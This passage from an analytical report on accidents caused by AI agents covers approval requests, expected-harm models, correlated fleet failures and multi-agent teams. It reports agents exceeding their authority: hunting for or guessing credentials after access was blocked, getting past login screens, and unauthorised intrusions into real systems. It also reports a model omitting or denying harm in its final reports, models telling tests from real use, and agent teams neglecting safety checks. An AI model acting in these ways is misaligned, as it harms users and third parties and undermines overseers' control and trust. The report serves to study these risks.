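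All of these factors belong mainly to the agent's surroundings. The model has more influence on whether the mistake happens, though the two experiments differ on how much. In ROGUE-AI, differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models only 2%. In the database experiment, permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% depending on the model, about as wide a range as between databases. Such comparisons depend on what the researchers chose to include. ROGUE-AI compared five fairly similar models across 108 very different situations, which makes the differences between models look small. Even so, in 39 replications some models did harm and others did not.

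The model also affects how well the other protections work. When a database blocked an action, agents sometimes looked for another way to do it. In one task, they tried to log in under guessed administrator names in 127 of 288 trials, and failed every time. In the trials with restricted accounts, agents came across a working administrator password 106 times and used it 24 times, mostly to make a change the user had asked for. Models also differ in whether they report damage, which affects how soon anyone starts to repair it. In the ROGUE-AI replications, Gemini's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

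### Are these just ordinary administration errors?

Much about these accidents is not specific to AI. System administrators deleted live databases long before AI agents existed, and the first part of the database experiment shows that a mistaken command does the same damage whoever issues it. The remedies are also old. Separate backups are standard practice, and in 1975 computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which is to give each user and program only the access it needs.

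But agents differ from human administrators in ways that affect how often such mistakes happen and who can prevent them.

An agent's mistake can do serious damage when the agent lacks local knowledge. An administrator who has worked somewhere for a month knows which server is live and whose jobs are running on it, but an agent may have only the text of the current session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched the company's computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have been a colleague's.

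Agents also respond to obstacles differently from employees, who would normally be expected to ask for access they lack. In another case from Anthropic's internal records, an agent whose login failed started searching for other credentials without asking. Anthropic calls such behaviour "overeager" because the agent is pursuing the user's goal but exceeds what the user authorised.

Agents are also more likely than people to repeat a mistake. Wang, Alam and colleagues returned 208 harmful sessions to the point of the first harmful step and had the same model choose again several times. They classed only 14 as rare slips. A person who has wiped a live database is unlikely to do it again the next week, but a model that has done so will probably do it again in the same situation, for any user with the same set-up.

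Finally, agents give an administrator's powers to people who have never been administrators. A company's IT department can separate test data from live data and check that its backups work, but a law professor renumbering pages has no IT department to prepare his laptop. Even Lemkin, who was building software, didn't know that his app had only one database. These precautions still work, but the agent's developer can't assume that anyone has taken them.

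Neither experiment put human administrators in the same situations, so we don't know whether agents make these mistakes more often than people do.

### What asking for approval achieves

Making the agent ask for approval before it acts looks like the simplest remedy, since it requires no knowledge of the particular hazard. How well it works depends on whether people read what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.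 A second AI model, which reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they were probably less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the study to support its decision to replace approval requests with the reviewing model. That model does worse on realistic cases. In an earlier Anthropic test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, and Anthropic advised against using it to replace careful human review on critical systems.

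Developers' accounts also suggest that they commonly approve agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often do this for at least one type of action. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully check most or all of the code that agents write. Developers of safety-critical systems reported more approvals without close review than other developers did for six of seven types of action.

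People do better in short sessions with plainly worded requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who judged every action blocked 20 percentage points more of the seven than those who first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data. The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably reduce the total time spent. Participants in this group mostly chose "ask me" as their rule (114 of 140 times), and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

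User review can fail to prevent damage, partly because approval requests often show too little to judge the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show a bare command on a single line. A harmless-looking command can run a script that does almost anything, so even an expert may learn little from reading the request. Zhong and colleagues found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of these the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do.

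People reviewing an agent's finished work can also miss its mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault. Participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but often missed those that didn't, while feeling confident that the work was correct.

Requiring approval also takes time and can leave work unfinished. When ROGUE-AI's simulated user had to confirm actions, GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without protection. The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation than without, but the two groups contained different tasks, so this doesn't show that confirmation helped them.

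Requests for approval seem to work better when there are fewer of them and they show something a person can judge. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspect the exact code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands unread. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that a request should show whether the action is recoverable. A developer could also let agents take reversible actions without asking, so that users get few enough requests to read those about irreversible actions.

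## How does accident risk grow as agents are used more widely?

If agents carry out twice as many tasks and nothing else changes, they cause about twice as many accidents. But models have become less destructive in some tests, while users give agents more freedom and connect them to more of their work. Whether total harm rises depends on which of these changes is larger.

### A model of expected harm

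Expected harm is the product of four factors:

expected harm per day = tasks per day × chance that a task meets a hazard × chance that the agent then errs × average severity after recovery

"After recovery" means that a deleted file counts for almost nothing if its owner can restore it in a minute.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million users each give an agent ten tasks a day, and that one task in 10,000 contains a serious hazard, such as tests that run on a live database. The agents then encounter 1,000 serious hazards across ten million tasks each day. If they err in two of these cases and a backup reverses one of the losses, there is about one irreversible loss a day, or one per ten million tasks. If that loss costs $10,000 and the reversed one costs nothing, the two accidents have an average severity of $5,000, and the expected harm is $10,000 a day.

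One loss per ten million tasks looks very different to a user and to a developer. If each task independently has a chance p of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one loss in n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in ten million, this gives:

| Who is using agents | Tasks | Chance of at least one irreversible loss |
|---|---|---|
| One user for a year | 3,650 | 0.04% |
| A company with 1,000 users for a year | 3.65 million | 31% |
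| All million users for a day | 10 million | 63% |
| All million users for a week | 70 million | 99.9% |

One person could use an agent for 50 years with less than a 2% chance of losing anything. People therefore can't learn much from their own experience with an agent about how many accidents it causes overall. The percentages in the table hold only if tasks fail independently, which they wouldn't if every agent received the same faulty update. The average of one loss a day doesn't depend on independence.

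### Why the worst accident also gets worse

More accidents also make an unusually bad one more likely. How much worse the worst accident gets depends on how quickly accidents become rarer as their cost rises. Suppose half of all accidents cost more than $1,000, a quarter more than $2,000, an eighth more than $3,000, and so on. The worst of 365 accidents would then typically cost about $8,500. With ten times as much use, and so 3,650 accidents, the worst would typically cost about $11,800, which is only about 40% more.

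Severities have a heavy tail if large losses become rare much more slowly than this. Suppose instead that every accident costs at least $1,000, one in ten costs more than $10,000, one in 100 more than $100,000, and so on. The worst of 365 accidents would then typically cost roughly $365,000, and the worst of 3,650 about ten times as much. More generally, if the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to 1/x^α, the worst of n accidents grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α). In this example α is 1. If α were 2, ten times as many accidents would make the worst one about three times as bad.

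A tail as heavy as the one with α = 1 also makes the average severity misleading. The average rises slowly as accidents accumulate, because occasional record losses raise it. A developer who estimated severity from the first year's accidents would probably underestimate the harm in later years, even if the agents and their users stayed the same.

It isn't clear that agent accidents have such a tail. The reported ones range from an unwanted purchase of eggs to a cloud outage, but the reports probably exaggerate how common serious accidents are. An agent's permissions and their knock-on effects also limit how much damage it can do. Tighter permissions can therefore make the worst accident much less severe, even if they barely change the number of accidents.

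### How this differs from narrow systems

Narrow systems follow the same formula, and a driverless taxi service that offers twice as many rides should also expect about twice as many accidents. But the factors behave differently:

| Factor | Driverless taxi service | General-purpose agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Journeys by road, in cities the company has chosen | Whatever users ask for |
| Hazards | Many, but mostly of familiar kinds, such as cyclists, roadworks and ice | Depend on each user's files, accounts and software |
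| Permissions | The car's design fixes what it can do | Users set them, sometimes more widely than they realise |
| Severity | A mistake can kill | Reported accidents mostly involve lost data, money or privacy |
| Third parties | People on or near the road | Anyone whose data, website or service an agent can affect |
| Growth | Requires more cars | Requires only more accounts |

For a safety case, it matters most whether the developer can list the hazards in advance. We can split the chance of an accident into a sum over hazards (ignoring tasks that meet several at once):

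chance of an accident per task = h1 × e1 + h2 × e2 + h3 × e3 + …

Here h1 is the chance that a task meets hazard 1, and e1 is the chance that the system errs when it does. A developer of self-driving taxis can name most of the important terms, estimate each h from driving records and measure each e on a test track. It can also remove a term, such as by keeping its cars off the road when it snows. Some hazards will still surprise the developer, but these should make up a small part of the sum.

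An agent's developer can't list the terms in the same way. Nobody at Anthropic could have known that one user's test folder held 614 pointers to his working files. Wide use also exposes hazards that testing is likely to miss. If a hazard occurs in one task in 100 million, a developer who tries the agent on 100,000 typical tasks has a 0.1% chance of encountering it, while a million users running ten tasks a day each will encounter it about every ten days.

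The list also gets longer as agents reach new kinds of users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, or single actions through a tool, by agents that customers had built on Claude. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Programmers usually keep old versions of their work and know what a staging environment is. If agents spread to people who don't, the chance of meeting a hazard and the average severity could both rise, in which case harm would grow faster than the number of tasks.

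Third parties are also harder to identify in advance. A taxi can only hit someone near it, but an agent can affect an organisation that has no connection with the user. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) discloses that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the cases it describes involved US government agencies' websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but the owners of those sites had no say in whether to accept the risk.

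An agent could well cause less harm per task than a taxi does per ride, because most of what agents do could not seriously hurt anyone, while a taxi passes people it could kill on almost every ride. But the agent's developer would find this harder to demonstrate.

### Are agents making fewer mistakes?

One Anthropic test suggests a steep fall in destructive behaviour. The test, described in the April 2026 system card (testing report) for Claude Mythos Preview, puts models in charge of a half-finished task on a simulated production system, meaning one that real users would depend on. The task is hard to complete without side effects, time is short, and no human is available to answer questions. A model fails if it takes an unauthorised destructive action or gives up without looking properly for a safe solution.

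*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card, reports failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. These rates count both destructive actions and giving up too easily, so they don't show exactly how much destructive behavior fell. Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of cases and gave up too easily in 0.5%.

If the same 31-fold improvement had happened in everyday use, people would have had to give agents 31 times as many tasks to keep the number of accidents constant. The available figures show use growing quickly, but by far less than 31-fold. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Neither figure measures the number of tasks, which may have grown faster than the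 number of users, since Claude Code's users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Most users also didn't benefit from the best result, because Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

Later models have not clearly continued the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a test using internal coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without proper authorisation. Researchers cut each session off just before that point and let several models continue for up to eight actions. Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to do something destructive, and both were more likely to than Opus 4.8. Mythos 5's destructive actions tended to affect more, such as a shared database instead of local code. In terms of the formula, the severity rose while the chance of an error stayed about the same.

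Anthropic adds that it flagged only 1–2% of sessions and that destructive behaviour remained rare. If each of the ten million daily tasks were a session, a 1% rate would still mean 100,000 flagged sessions a day, though many of these would do little or no lasting harm.

The results for September's model are also mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, rates the model slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5. Monitoring of Anthropic's internal traffic found that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions to achieve a user's goal in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, probably less often than Mythos 5. But an agent may produce dozens of responses in one task, and at 50 per task, a rate of 0.01% would mean 50,000 such cases a day in the running example. This is an upper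 limit, and another safeguard blocked several of the cases that Anthropic describes.

### Why a test rate is not an accident rate

A single model's results vary widely between tests. Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of cases on the simulated production system. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that in an earlier version of the test with interrupted coding sessions, it was destructive 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. A higher rate is expected in that test, because every session began where another run had already gone wrong.

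The chance of an error can be as high as 100% for a particular hazard. Anthropic's September system card describes a test in which models had to do a task on a computer that showed a login screen, but weren't given the password. Every Claude model in use at the time tried to get past the screen in every run. Anthropic found that some of its training tasks had accidentally rewarded this, and it removed about half of its computer-use training environments until it could fix them. Training can therefore make a model worse on one hazard even as the model improves greatly on another.

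In terms of the formula, these tests measure only the chance that an agent errs once it has met a hazard. Their rates will therefore usually be much higher than the accident rate in everyday use, as with the ROGUE-AI replications. But they can also understate how often agents err in situations that nobody thought to test.

Accident rates can depend heavily on whether a hazard is present. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to others. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, largely of tests and training, and found no other incident as serious, which gives a rate of one per 120 million transcripts. An earlier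 search had found three of the four incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of one per 47,000. The rate is about 2,500 times higher when we count only sessions in which the hazard could have been present.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, showed Mythos 5 pairs of sessions, one real and one an artificial copy, and asked which was real. Mythos 5 was right 84% of the time and Mythos Preview 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. The institute was studying whether models sabotage research, so the result doesn't show that Mythos 5 recognised the tests of destructive actions. But it does make good behaviour in simulations weaker evidence about real use.

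### How much freedom users give agents

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy gives a rough picture of the other factors in late 2025 and early 2026. In the sample of nearly a million tool calls, 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. (That this matches Mythos Preview's failure rate is a coincidence.)

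Only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, but that is still a large number in total. If each of the ten million daily tasks takes 50 actions, agents take 500 million actions a day, and about four million of them are irreversible. Users will have wanted nearly all of these. But to cause no more than one irreversible loss a day, agents could make a harmful mistake in at most one of the four million.

The true share of irreversible actions could be higher or lower. Claude classified the actions one at a time, often without information about the surrounding system. Some of the riskiest actions were probably simulated, and there may have been safeguards that Claude had no record of. But an action can also look reversible when it isn't, such as running tests that turn out to use live data.

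Users tend to give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Among people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Half of all stretches of unsupervised work lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. These figures predate Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default, so people probably approve individual actions less often now.

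Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that they had switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in, and Anthropic does not conclude that they have stopped paying attention. Claude also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Watching works well when an agent goes wrong slowly, but not for a sudden deletion like the one at PocketOS.

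Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex and harder to follow, from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

The factors in the formula are linked, because when agents make fewer mistakes, people have good reason to give them more tasks, wider permissions and less supervision. If a new model makes mistakes a tenth as often, but its users respond by giving it five times as many tasks and permissions that make the average accident three times as severe, expected harm rises by half. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* attributes a similar view to Anthropic, which considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Mythos Preview could do more damage when it went wrong, its methods were harder for people to follow, and it was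 useful enough that people would want to supervise it less. Anthropic urged the first organisations that used it not to leave it unmonitored where a reckless action could do harm that was hard to reverse.

### Could accidents become rarer because agents replace people?

People also delete the wrong files and send emails to the wrong address. If an agent does a job that a person would otherwise have done, the person no longer makes mistakes doing it. An agent that causes one accident a day could therefore be an improvement if people doing the same work would have caused more.

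Whether it is depends on how much of the agent's work replaces human work. Let a be the expected harm per task when an agent does it, b the expected harm when a person does it, and r the share of the agents' tasks that people would otherwise have done themselves. Total harm falls only if

a < r × b

Suppose people cause an irreversible loss once per million tasks, ten times the agents' rate in the running example. Using agents then reduces losses only if people would otherwise have done more than 10% of the ten million daily tasks. If people would have done half of them, they would have caused five losses a day, compared with the agents' one. If they would have done only 5%, they would have caused one loss every two days, so the agents double the number.

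Nobody has good figures for r. Baude would presumably have renumbered his pages himself, so his agent replaced human work, but Lemkin's app might never have existed without an agent. Since agents make work cheaper, people will probably ask for more of it, and the more they ask for, the safer agents have to be for the total to fall. People may also spend the time an agent saves them on other tasks, where they can make other mistakes.

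There is slightly more evidence on whether agents err less than people, but it covers only the review of single commands. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the reviewing model blocked far more of them than the paid testers did. That gives some support to replacing people in that job, but it doesn't show that an agent deletes the wrong database less often than an administrator would.

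There are plausible arguments both that agents are more accident-prone than people doing the same work and that they are less. An agent doesn't get tired or bored on the two-hundredth file, and it can read all of the documentation before it starts. A person usually knows more about the particular workplace, and works slowly enough for someone to notice a mistake before it spreads. Even if agents and people make the same number of errors, the severity may differ. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview was asked to stop one evaluation and stopped everybody's, despite specific warnings to be careful. A careless employee could have done the same, so this one case can't show whether agents or people are worse.

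The answer also depends on whom we compare the agent with. An experienced administrator would probably avoid many of the traps in the ROGUE-AI replications, but a contractor on their first day or a professor with no technical training might not. Agents increasingly work for people who have no administrator, so the professor may often be the fairer comparison.

Driverless taxi companies can compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers on similar roads. Agents have no equivalent, because employers don't normally count the files that staff delete by accident, and a "task" is not a standard unit like a mile. Researchers would do better to compare similar teams with and without agents, counting every irreversible loss, whoever caused it, including losses from work the team would not have done without an agent. Such a study would have to be large. If people cause one irreversible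 loss per million tasks, a team of 100 doing ten tasks each per day would average one loss about every 1,000 working days.

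## When do many agents fail at once?

The expected-harm model gives an average, which doesn't depend on whether accidents come one at a time or all together, but accidents that come together can do more damage. Railway took about three days to recover PocketOS's data, and would probably have taken much longer if thousands of customers had needed the same help in the same week.

Agents can fail together because something they share goes wrong, which engineers call a common-cause failure. They can also fail together because one agent's actions affect the others. There is good evidence that both happen on a small scale, but much less evidence about whole societies.

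### What copies of a model share

A situation that misleads one copy of a model will probably mislead the others, because all the copies run on the same weights, the numbers from training that determine how the model responds. The ROGUE-AI replays offer some support for this, since a model that had done harm usually did it again from the same starting point. Human administrators who trained in different places tend to make different mistakes.

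Agents also share other things:

- Updates: a developer can change the model, or the harness that carries out its commands, for every user within hours.
- Tools: if a popular file-copying tool handles pointers badly, agents built on different models may all delete the wrong files with it.
- Cloud services: an outage at the company that runs the model stops its agents in the middle of their tasks, including any that have deleted an old file and not yet written the new one.
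- Situations: a new version of an operating system might move a folder on millions of computers in the same week.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of a shared situation. In its experiment, groups of nine agents chose which service to send a request to, and at best eight of the nine requests could succeed. When all nine saw the same record of past successes, their choices coincided and capacity went unused. The researchers then added a random number to each agent's instructions. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others they got different ones, but the full set of instructions was the same in both conditions. Agents running on Sol and Gemini chose each service about equally often in both conditions, but the groups' results differed markedly, which testing the agents one at a time would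 not have revealed.

### How correlation changes the total

Suppose N agents each have a loss with standard deviation s, which measures how far the loss typically falls from its average. Let r be the correlation between any two agents' losses, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Then

variance of total losses = N s² (1 + (N − 1) r)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Each agent contributes s² to it, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents adds r s². A million agents form nearly a trillion such pairs, so even with a tiny r, the pairs can add more to the variance than the individual agents do.

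Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day. A million agents then have 100 failures a day on average. If they fail independently, the standard deviation is about 10, so most days have between 80 and 120 failures. If the correlation r between any two agents' failures is 0.001, the standard deviation is about 316.

| Agents | Average failures per day | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if r = 0.001 |
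|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 1 million | 100 | 10 | 316 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 100 | 31,600 |

If agents fail independently, the daily total becomes more predictable as the fleet grows, and at 100 million agents its standard deviation is 1% of the average. With the small correlation, the standard deviation stays at more than three times the average, however many agents there are.

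When failures are rare, even a correlation of 0.001 between agents matters. If one agent fails, the chance that another fails on the same day is 11 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

The standard deviation doesn't show how many agents fail on a bad day. For example, the correlation would be roughly the same if about 90 agents failed on 999 days out of 1,000, and 10,000 failed on the remaining day because a faulty update made 1% of all agents fail. A developer who kept records for a year would have about a 69% chance of never seeing the bad day, in which case the records would look as if the agents failed independently.

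### Why a common shock does not average out

An insurer with many customers can predict the total cost of house fires, because a fire in one house has little to do with a fire across town. An earthquake damages the whole city at once, and insuring more houses there doesn't make the loss per house any more predictable. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply this reasoning to fleets of agents that share a model. Both work at the US Federal Reserve, though they write for themselves. Their model starts from a simple sum:

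loss of one agent = common shock + the agent's own loss

The shock costs every agent M with probability p, and otherwise costs nothing. When we average over a large fleet, the agents' own losses settle close to their mean, m. The shock doesn't settle, because it hits every agent at the same time. To measure how bad the worst cases are, Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, which here is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. If the shock happens less than 5% of the time, then for a very large fleet

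expected shortfall per agent = M × p / 0.05 + m

In this example, M is 1, p is 3% and m is 0.15. The shock therefore occurs in three-fifths of the worst 5% of cases, and the expected shortfall is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, compared with an average loss of 0.18 across all cases. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave an expected shortfall of 0.752. Without the shock, the expected shortfall would fall towards 0.15 as the number of agents grew.

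Staged release gives an update to a small share of users first, which reduces the share of agents that a faulty update can reach. A second version of the model, for irreversible harm, includes this share as g. With the example numbers, the expected shortfall is 0.01 + 0.294g, which is 0.304 if every agent has the update and about 0.025 if 5% do.

Staging an update protects the remaining users only until they get it too, so the developer has to notice any fault while the first group is using it. A fault that appears only in a rare situation could easily be missed. Staging also doesn't help when the common cause of failure is a cloud service or a weakness in weights that everybody already uses.

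Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention or less sharing, not monitoring, can reduce the irreversible part of the risk. This follows from their assumption that review comes too late to stop an irreversible action. They acknowledge that the conclusion weakens if review can block some of these actions, and Anthropic's test of its reviewing model showed that it sometimes can.

All the numbers in the model are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee say the central open problem is estimating the real values, because a fleet may have had only one fleet-wide failure, or none.

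### Autonomous weapons and driverless taxis

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raised this concern about autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He reasoned that if one soldier misidentifies a target, another in the same position might not, but weapons running the same software would probably all make the same mistake. They could keep attacking the wrong targets until somebody intervened or they ran out of ammunition. Scharre therefore argued that the risk depends on how much damage a weapon can do before a human stops it, as well as on how often it fails.

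Waymo's driverless taxis have since provided a civilian example. In certain circumstances, a taxi that had stopped for a school bus would drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release up to the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. It affected 3,067 vehicles, and Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

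NHTSA opened its investigation over one incident, but inferred that similar ones had probably happened already, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The fleet's cars share software, so a mistake by one car is much stronger evidence of similar mistakes by the others than one human driver's mistake would be about other drivers.

The taxis shared a fault, but each failed only when it met a school bus in certain circumstances, so they did not all fail at once and Waymo had time to respond. A fault triggered by a particular date would have affected them all together and left no such time. Waymo also controlled the software centrally, which helped it update every affected vehicle by 17 November.

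But the update may not have fixed the defect. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, is examining incidents from January 2026 in Austin. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

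Waymo recalled its taxis over two more software faults in 2026. On faster roads, they might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). They could also enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a repair for the second fault, according to NHTSA. An agent's developer could similarly withdraw a tool from every user, but might struggle to restrict it only where the fault is dangerous. For example, a coding agent's developer usually can't tell which users' tests run on live data.

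### Would different models fail separately?

If agents ran on many different models, a fault in one model would affect fewer people. But each user has a reason to choose the best model available, even if everyone ends up depending on the same one. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised this problem in 2021 (*Monoculture Robust Learning*, 2026). They showed that a shared way of scoring candidates can look best to each decision-maker and still make everyone worse off overall, because the errors coincide.

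Models from different companies may also share weaknesses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods and architectures as possible causes.

We can't use those figures as r in the variance formula, because they measure forecasting errors rather than agent accidents. Correlated errors also don't have to mean a shared flaw. If two sensible forecasters both give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both are wrong by 90 percentage points in the same direction. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on what we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we include.

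ROGUE-AI's results are closer to the accidents that matter here. In about a third of the replications, only some models did harm, so using a mix of models would have limited the damage. But the situation affected the outcome far more than the choice of model did, so mixing models seems likely to help much less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

### How a fault spreads from agent to agent

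Agents increasingly read each other's work. One agent might put a wrong price into a shared spreadsheet, a second might invoice customers at that price, and a third might chase them for payment. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this a cascading reliability failure. It also describes "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently.

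Nagaraj and Lee model the spread with a branching ratio, β, the average number of further agents to which each affected agent passes the fault. If β is below 1, the fault dies out. One initial failure then affects 1/(1 − β) agents on average, which is two if β is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If β is above 1, the fault can reach a large share S of the whole fleet, given by

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

An outbreak reaches 31% of the fleet when β is 1.2 and 80% when β is 2. Dividing the fleet into groups that can't affect each other confines a fault to the group where it started.

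Faults can spread by more than one route, such as shared passwords and messages between agents. If β is 0.8 for the first route and 0.4 for the second, a fault would die out on either route alone, but the combined β is 1.2, so it could keep spreading. This assumes that an affected agent can pass the fault on by both routes, however it was affected. A company that checks only its agents' technical connections could wrongly conclude that outbreaks can't happen.

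Nobody knows what β is for agents in everyday use. Nagaraj and Lee discuss one experiment that is fairly reassuring. Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a study of herding among finance professionals, using language models instead of people. The models followed their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the humans, and fewer of their decisions were part of a cascade (0% to 9%, compared with about 20%). When instructed to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd in situations where that was profitable. How readily agents copy each other's mistakes may therefore depend on their operators' instructions.

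### When nobody in the team checks

Agents in a team can also do harm because each leaves a problem for the others to handle. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams did better on business goals but worse on ethical ones.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the reason. In their main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Either one agent wrote the whole program, or a manager agent divided the work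 among eight programming agents. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which means they missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1, and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

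Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because someone else might act. The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model.

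Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification and give one programmer responsibility for the whole program's safety and authority to change any file. The study covers only Claude models and tasks designed to have conflicting goals, so we don't know how large the gap is in ordinary work.

The finding complicates the advice to keep agents strictly to their assignments. That advice may prevent accidents like the one at PocketOS, where an agent went beyond its task and deleted something it shouldn't have, but agents that follow it will miss dangers that no assignment covers. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents under test joined in an unsanctioned intrusion, and investigators found none that tried to warn a human.

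### When agents work for different people

The agents in those teams had a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that each serve a different user and compete for something limited. It uses 77 scenarios in four settings to compare a single agent serving everyone with a group in which each person has their own agent and the agents can communicate. The single agent did better in every setting. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them. Scores are shares of the best achievable result, except in the clinic, where the score is the share of urgent patients booked in time without leaving a displaced patient unbooked.

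| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers share an overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers share a queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% |
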